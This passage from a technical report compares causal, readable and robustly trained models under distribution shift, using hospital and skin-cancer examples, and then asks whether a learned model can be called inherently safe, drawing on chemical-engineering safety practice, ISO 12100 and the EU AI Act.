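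Now suppose the model is used at a fourth school, where the course is harder still, students study for 8 hours on average and the average score is 20. The pooled regression predicts 31. A rule that starts from the pooled average and adds the true effect of 5 points an hour does much worse, predicting 60. Knowing the causal effect of study doesn't help when the unrecorded cause has changed. But a model that also includes each school's average hours can account for how hard the course is, and predicts 20. The thickness of the textbook might also indicate how hard the course is, although a thicker book does not itself lower scores.

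Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with four linear regressions. The first used only the feature $X$ and got the direction of its effect wrong, as did IRM and group DRO. The second added summary statistics of $X$ for each environment, such as its mean, and recovered the right direction. The third included a feature related to the confounder and predicted better still, and the fourth included the confounder itself and predicted best.

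They also offer a general argument, based on how much information a model's predictions contain about the outcome. They split this quantity into three parts:

- the information that the features carry about the outcome within each environment;
- adjustments for how the features, the outcome and the relation between them differ across environments;
- a deduction for any information in the features that the predictions fail to use.

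They then argue that the adjustments cancel out when a hidden confounder shifts, provided the features are all causes or all effects of the outcome. On that view, a developer should learn as much as possible about each environment instead of looking for one relation that holds in all of them.

This argument is weaker than the simulation. When the features are causes, it assumes that learning the outcome never reduces the difference in features between environments. That assumption fails if the confounder largely determines both the features and the outcome, because the outcome then reveals which environment a case came from. The measurements on real data are also doubtful. For seven of eight datasets, the estimated change in the relation between features and outcome is about 2, but a yes-or-no outcome carries at most 1 bit of information. The datasets probably have hidden confounders, but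 these figures don't show how much the confounders matter.

The accuracy figures are more informative. Reddy and colleagues reused the feature sets from the earlier study. The table gives accuracy in new environments, averaged over several datasets and five random choices of settings.

| Method | Strict causes | Arguable causes | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
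| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

(VREx penalises differences in loss between environments.) Using all features worked best for boosted trees and IRM, while the arguable causes were slightly better for the other three methods. The strict causes came last for every method, about 2 to 7 points behind the next set. For boosted trees, the most accurate method, adding the arguable causes gave nearly all the improvement, and the remaining features added only 0.3 points. Those remaining features may include stand-ins for hidden confounders, but the benefit from these stand-ins looks small here.

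### Choosing between models with a few new cases

A developer who can label some cases at the new hospital doesn't need to guess as much about which features will remain reliable. Kostin and colleagues used linear models and the skin cancer example to work out when causal knowledge helps such a developer. At the new hospital, the two causes (inherited risk and sun exposure) and the recording of a mole's colour have each shifted by $t$ standard deviations of their random variation. Texture responds to the disease as before.

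In their equations, the expected squared error at the new hospital depends on the features as follows. The last column also comes from these equations.

| Shift, $t$ | All features | Causes and texture | Causes only | Inherited risk only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.50 | 1 | 27 |

The model with all features has an error of $1/3+t^2/9$. This is the lowest error of the four models for shifts up to about 1.2, and it is lower than that of the model built only on the causes for shifts up to about 2.4. This fits the results on the 16 tasks if natural shifts are mostly modest. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features became the most accurate only after a strong shift.

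The last column shows the risk of incomplete causal knowledge. If the training data came from two hospitals that differed only in inherited risk, invariant causal prediction would correctly identify inherited risk as a cause but miss sun exposure. A model that uses only inherited risk performs worst in the table, and its error has no upper limit.

With labelled cases from the new hospital, the developer can compare the candidates directly. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in error between the best candidate and the others, and $M$ the number of candidates that survive a first check. If the best candidate is accurate enough and the old data are plentiful, the number of new cases needed is roughly

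$$n\gtrsim\frac{\log M}{\Delta}$$

up to a constant factor. There is also a minimum number of cases, which grows with the number of features but not with the accuracy that the developer wants. Learning a linear model from the new cases alone has no such advantage, because halving its excess error takes about twice as many cases.

The procedure that achieves this has three stages:

1. Train one candidate on the old data for each plausible set of features, and train a separate model on half of the new cases.
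2. Discard any candidate whose predictions differ too much from those of the separate model. If none survive, use the separate model.
3. On the other half of the new cases, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours the accurate ones. Discard any candidate that strays too far from the average, and repeat until the list stops changing.

The obvious alternative is to pick the candidate with the fewest errors on the new cases, but in general that can require about $1/\Delta^2$ cases. With a gap $\Delta$ of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 cases instead of 100.

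Kostin and colleagues also proved that with two candidates and fewer than about $1/\Delta$ new cases, no method can reliably avoid an extra error proportional to $\Delta$. This limit is mild, because the choice is hard only when the candidates are similar, and a wrong choice then adds little error.

Large shifts make it easier to choose between stable and unstable models. In linear models where the shift is added to the features, an unstable candidate's error grows with the square of the shift, while a stable candidate's error stays the same. In the skin cancer simulation, four labelled cases were enough for small and large shifts. For medium shifts, the procedure sometimes kept an unstable model and did worse than the stable one, but using eight cases removed much of that problem.

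### Cases where causal methods won

The clearest success for causal variables comes from the laboratory light tunnel. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) fitted linear models to 100 measurements to predict one light sensor's reading, then tested them again after changing the lamp's brightness, the polarising filters' alignment or the sensor settings. The model that used only causal parents had the most stable error across all these conditions. Models with extra variables were more accurate under the original conditions but less accurate whenever a change affected one of those variables.

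This is the trade-off that the theorem describes, in a real physical system. The case is unusually favourable because the builders knew the causes, having designed the device, and made the changes deliberately. They warn that a method that works in the tunnel may fail on a more complex system, such as the signals inside a cell.

Kostin and colleagues ran a harder test in the tunnel, leaving out some variables so that these acted as hidden confounders. They trained models on data from three sets of conditions and tested them on a fourth, very different set. An ordinary model with all the features had the highest error, followed by anchor regression. A model limited to the features chosen by invariant causal prediction had a lower error than either. But on measurements of gene activity in human cells, invariant causal prediction rejected every possible set of features, probably because so many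 relevant genes were missing from the data.

Hospital data give more modest support. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* tests the method and a new version based on boosted trees on nine databases from three continents. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine level, a sign of kidney trouble, 24 hours ahead. With a suitable penalty, the boosted version cut the squared error by about 1 per cent on four of the databases and by about 3 per cent on the records of a children's hospital in China, which differed most from the training data.

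Some of these small gains were equivalent to a lot of data. On certain databases, a model trained only on local patients needed about twice as many of them to match anchor regression as to match the ordinary model. The penalty is hard to choose because it has to reflect how different the new hospital will be. The usual method, leaving out one training database at a time, produced penalties that were too weak for the most unusual hospitals. At the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients did as well as the one trained on all the outside data, so collecting local records may be a better use of effort.

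Anchor regression keeps every feature, so its success doesn't show that excluding variables works. Much the same is true of *CAFE* (2026), which describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to build new features from existing ones. On American census data, the system kept between 91.4 and 95.2 per cent of its performance when tested in other states or four years later. In two of three such tests, a rival system that built features from correlations did worse than the original features alone. This is good evidence that a careless search for correlations can reduce robustness. But retaining most of its performance doesn't make a model accurate, since a model that gives everyone the same answer can do that too.

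*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) comes closer to causal selection. Its method selects features that keep both the average loss and its variation between environments low. On real tabular datasets, these features predicted better in new environments than those chosen by competing methods. Because the method selects for stability, it can keep a reliable symptom that a strict causal rule would exclude.

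### Protection against a rare, large shift

The theorem concerns the worst case, while the 16 tasks measure accuracy under shifts that happened to be in the data. A causal model could therefore be less accurate on all 16 tasks and still be the safer choice if it prevented a disaster on another.

Sixteen tasks are too few to rule out that causal selection sometimes does better. If the tasks were a random sample of the situations in which people use such models, its losing on all 16 would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with its winning in up to 17 per cent of situations. The true figure could be higher, because the tasks were not a random sample and researchers had assembled most of them from well-known public datasets.

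The skin cancer example suggests how common a large shift must be to justify the accuracy lost by leaving features out. If a shift of 5 occurs with probability $p$ and nothing changes otherwise, the model with all features has an average error of $0.33+2.78p$. The model with the causes and texture has a lower average error if $p$ exceeds 6 per cent, and the model with only the causes does if $p$ exceeds 24 per cent. For a shift of 10, the thresholds fall to 1.5 and 6 per cent. They would fall further if a few very large errors did more harm than many small ones, as they might in medicine.

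So keeping stable effects gives the protection with much less loss of accuracy, provided the developer judges correctly which effects are stable. The strict causal model doesn't require that judgement, but it has to include every cause. This wasn't possible in the diabetes task, and a model that lacks important causes is less accurate than the full model and isn't covered by the theorem's guarantee.

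The light tunnel is the only one of these systems in which a model restricted to known causal parents showed the promised stability. The hospital and survey data described here contain no comparable result. Nastl and Hardt suggest two settings in which to look for one. The first is the old problem of predicting deaths from pneumonia, with a model trained on hospital patients and used on people outside hospital. The second is predicting deaths in a hospital that has changed its clinical information system. Such a change can suddenly alter how staff record dozens of features while the patients and their illnesses stay the same, which is close to what the theorem assumes.

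## Whether a learned model can be called inherently safe

Readable rules, causal variables and robust training protect against different faults. The differences are easiest to see when developers build each kind of model from the same hospital records.

### One set of records, three models

Imagine two hospitals that pool their records to predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that doctors can admit those patients. The records have four faults:

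- Patients with asthma rarely died, because both hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.
- A blood test shows how ill a patient is, but the laboratory that serves both hospitals will soon buy a new machine that gives lower readings.
- Each hospital has its own admission form, and one hospital takes sicker patients, so the type of form predicts death.
- The records count only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home to die appears as a survivor.

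The readable version is an additive model that uses every feature, and doctors check its curves. The causal version is a neural network that uses only facts that affect survival, such as age, smoking and chronic illness. The robust version is a neural network that uses every feature, trained with group DRO on groups defined by hospital and outcome.

| Fault | Readable version | Causal version | Robust version |
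|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma looks protective | Excluded if a doctor notices | Remains | Remains |
| Blood test readings will change | Probably remains | Excluded | Remains |
| Form reveals the hospital | Excluded if a doctor notices | Excluded | Reduced |
| Deaths at home are missing | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The causal version keeps the asthma pattern because asthma affects survival. Robust training also keeps it, because both hospitals treated these patients alike and so the pattern holds in every mixture of the groups. Only someone who reads the model is likely to find the pattern.

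Reading the model doesn't help much with the blood test. The test's curve rises with the severity of the illness, as a doctor would expect, and nothing on the graph shows that the laboratory is about to change its machine. The causal version is safe from the change because the developer left the test out, since it measures illness without affecting survival. Robust training doesn't protect against the change, because no mixture of the old records contains the new readings.

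None of the three properties corrects for deaths missing from the records. A reader might suspect the problem from an odd curve, for instance one that showed a low risk for patients with terminal cancer because many of them died at home, but fixing it requires better records.

### Methods that combine readability and causation

A readable version restricted to causes would deal with the first three faults, provided the doctors noticed the asthma curve. Most readable models are not restricted to causes. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which describes the CORELS algorithm, warns that its rule lists are "predictive only" and unsuitable for making policy, partly because they are not causal models.

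A falling rule list is a rule list in which the predicted risk falls from each rule to the next. In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2014) give an example in which patients with a history of heart disease have a 7 per cent risk of stroke, other patients with high blood pressure have a 4 per cent risk, and everyone else has a 1 per cent risk. In 2015 they adapted the format to treatments with the causal falling rule list, which sorts patients by how much a treatment helps them, with the largest benefit at the top.

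For the two hospitals, such a list might show that intensive care cuts the risk of death by 10 percentage points for patients with asthma and by 2 points for most others. These estimates are closer to what the doctors need than a prediction of who will die under existing care. But estimating the benefit for patients with asthma requires data on similar patients who did not get intensive care, and these hospitals have hardly any. "Causal" also has a different meaning here, because the list estimates the effect of a treatment and the features that define its groups need not cause anything.

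Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, combine readable rules with the search for causal parents. Their model is a short list of conditions, and it predicts the outcome only if a case meets all of them. For the hospitals, the algorithm would work as follows:

1. Take each candidate condition, such as "over 65", and look at the patients who don't meet it. The model would call all of them low-risk.
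2. Reject the condition if the death rate among those patients clearly differs between the hospitals.
3. Score each remaining condition by the number of survivors it correctly rules out, minus a penalty for each death it wrongly rules out. Add the condition with the highest score.
4. Set aside the patients it rules out, and repeat with the rest. Stop when the death rate among the remaining patients no longer differs between the hospitals.
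5. If desired, prune the list by removing any condition that the model can lose without making the outcome depend on the hospital again.

If 4 per cent of patients aged 65 or under die at each hospital, the algorithm may use the condition "over 65". If a condition based on the admission form excludes patients whose death rate is 3 per cent at one hospital and 9 per cent at the other, the algorithm rejects it.

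Invariant causal prediction has to test every subset of the features, whereas the running time of this method grows only in proportion to the number of candidate conditions. This speed depends on the strong assumption that, apart from random noise, the outcome follows from several conditions holding at once. The method also assumes that the environment does not affect the outcome directly.

In simulations that met these assumptions, Godon and colleagues generated data in which an effect of the outcome predicted it better than its two causes did, and added between one and seven irrelevant features. Their method relied only on the causes in 96 to 99 per cent of runs. Decision trees and the ordinary set covering machine, which lacks the invariance tests, never did. Invariant causal prediction matched the new method with up to five irrelevant features, but succeeded in only 9 per cent of runs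 with six and in none with seven. The new method still succeeded in at least 86 per cent of runs with up to 200 irrelevant features.

Godon and colleagues also tried six real datasets, using the lists of causes that Nastl and Hardt had drawn up. Their method selected more causal features than the ordinary version on four datasets and about as many on a fifth. It was usually less accurate:

| Task | Error, ordinary version | Error, causal version |
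|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 19% | 19% |
| High income | 27% | 32% |
| Students' answers | 7% | 11% |
| College completion | 8% | 11% |
| Hospital readmission with diabetes | 38% | 46% |
| Use of health care | 27% | 34% |

Godon and colleagues describe the ordinary version as slightly more accurate, which seems to understate the difference, since the causal version made roughly 50% more mistakes about students' answers. The experiment also couldn't show any gain in robustness. The researchers split each dataset at random, so the test half came from the same environments as the training half.

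The method wouldn't reject the asthma pattern either, because asthma had the same relation to death at both hospitals. But the lists in these experiments had at most ten conditions, so a doctor would have a good chance of spotting "does not have asthma" among the signs of high risk.

### Removing one hazard can create another

A model that leaves out the blood test is safe from a change in the laboratory's machine, but it makes more mistakes when the machine hasn't changed. Chemical engineers know this kind of conflict well. Hendershot describes a plant that replaces a flammable, toxic solvent with supercritical carbon dioxide. The new solvent doesn't burn, but the process needs high temperature and pressure, which are also hazards.

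Suppose the hospitals see 1,000 pneumonia patients a year. A model with the blood test is wrong about 80 of them, and a model without it is wrong about 110. If the laboratory changes its machine and nobody corrects for the lower readings, the model with the test is wrong about 200 in a year. Dropping the test then adds 30 mistakes in a normal year and prevents 90 in a year with uncorrected readings, so it reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than a quarter of years have uncorrected readings.

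An add-on safeguard could change this calculation. If the staff always noticed the new readings and corrected for them within a month, there would be about 10 extra mistakes instead of 120, and dropping the test would make little sense. Hendershot says inherent measures are usually, but not always, the most reliable.

Hendershot describes a compromise in the design of air bags. Early air bags sometimes killed small passengers in minor collisions. Disarming them removed that hazard but left people unprotected in serious crashes, so manufacturers designed air bags that inflated with less force. A developer can likewise keep the blood test but limit how much it can change a prediction. This reduces the hazard without eliminating it and keeps most of the useful information.

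Designers can't always foresee the new hazard a substitution introduces. In the 1930s, manufacturers replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and scientists discovered only much later that CFCs damage the environment. Engineers still call such substitutions inherently safer with respect to fire and poisoning, because the term applies to one hazard at a time.

The term can apply to a learned model in the same limited way. A developer can check the claim that the hospital model is "inherently safer with respect to a change of laboratory machine" by altering the readings and seeing whether any prediction changes. Calling the model "inherently safe" without that qualification would suggest that it has no hazards left, which nobody could show. Even when making the narrower claim, the developer should report the extra everyday mistakes alongside it.

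### Whether design can ever be finished

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, judged that AI was "far from reaching" inherent safety, for several reasons. Nobody writes a full specification for a neural network, because it learns its task from examples. People can't trace its behaviour to a design requirement. Proving that it behaves correctly is computationally intractable in general. So they turned to safe fail, using programs that detect a network's errors while the car is moving, and to safety margins, using training for robustness.

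Mohseni and colleagues drew their conclusion about networks that process camera images and other complex data. They noted that simple models of a few sensor readings are much easier to verify, so the conclusion applies less strongly to an additive model with 46 features.

Mohseni also led the later survey *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, which includes inherently safe design among its three strategies but still describes complete testing as infeasible for images and video. The survey applies the term "inherently safe design" to error-free models, a much stricter standard than excluding one known hazard.

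A broader objection is that nobody can list all the hazards in advance. In his talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) argues that "design is never finished" when a system works in an open world. A design optimised against known hazards can remain vulnerable to new ones. He therefore treats safety as a task for the whole organisation around a model. The organisation has to watch for anomalies and near misses and be ready to redesign the system.

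Dietterich doesn't think automatic monitoring alone can solve the problem, because no method is guaranteed to detect everything new. In one experiment, he and a colleague tested a network on images from categories that were not in its training data. The network's internal features for many of these images were similar to those for familiar ones, so a detector that relied on those features could not identify them as new.

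He is more hopeful about finding hazards before use. In a study of software that detects runways, a guided search found failures in 57.2 per cent of the cases it tried, compared with 0.6 per cent for random sampling. In another, researchers altered the movements of vehicles in simulated traffic to make a self-driving system fail, which raised the number of collisions by 376 per cent. After retraining on the altered scenes, the system collided less often, but still in 17.7 per cent of cases, which is a high rate even for scenes chosen to be difficult.

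Dietterich's argument rules out any claim that a model is permanently safe, but inherently safe design still reduces the number of mistakes that safeguards have to catch. Suppose a model contains ten misleading patterns, each of which causes 20 wrong predictions a year, and doctors catch 80 per cent of all mistakes. Of the 200 mistakes a year, 40 get through. If the developer removes five of the patterns, only 20 get through. To achieve the same result by checking alone, the doctors would have to catch 90 per cent.

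Removing the patterns might add 30 everyday mistakes, and 6 of those would get through, but the total would still be well below 40. A model that doesn't use the blood test also needs no alarm for a new machine, a new supplier or a mislabelled unit of measurement.

### How standards and law rank the measures

Safety rules for machines already put design first. ISO 12100, the machinery standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010), sets out general principles that include a three-step method. Designers begin with inherently safe design, then add guards and other protective measures for the risks that remain, and finally inform users about any risk that is left. The steps follow this order because, according to an earlier edition (ISO, 2003), measures built into a machine are likely to stay effective, while "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated"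 and users may ignore instructions. ISO's draft revision keeps the three steps.

The 2003 edition defines the first step more broadly than Möller and Hansson do, including reducing risks through the choice of design features as well as avoiding hazards. Under that definition, robust training could count as inherently safe design, even though Varshney and Alemzadeh class it as a safety reserve.

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar order for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 9(5), providers must:

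1. eliminate or reduce the identified risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible";
2. where appropriate, add measures to control the risks that they can't eliminate;
3. give information to the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them.

The Act requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable. Providers must therefore assess hazards one by one, as Hendershot recommends, and also judge the total risk. A provider who removed the blood test would have to count the extra everyday mistakes this caused towards that total.

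None of this requires a readable model. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, which a provider could try to achieve with a post hoc explanation of an opaque model.

Of the three properties, the Act names only robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets this as resilience against disruptions to performance. But Article 15 doesn't prescribe robust training, and it allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, which are add-on safeguards.

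These articles don't mention causal variables, but the order of measures in Article 9(5) could sometimes require a provider to exclude a feature. If the provider of the hospital model knew that the model relied on the type of admission form, and could retrain it without that feature at little cost, a warning in the instructions would hardly be enough.

The requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products, so the later date would probably apply to the hospital model. The Commission may limit some requirements where a product's own safety law gives equal protection.

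AI in machinery is now regulated separately. The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The amended Act also discourages the continual redesign that Dietterich recommends. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sold the hospital model before the requirements took effect could therefore avoid them by leaving a faulty design alone, but would have to meet them in full if it removed the fault through a significant redesign.
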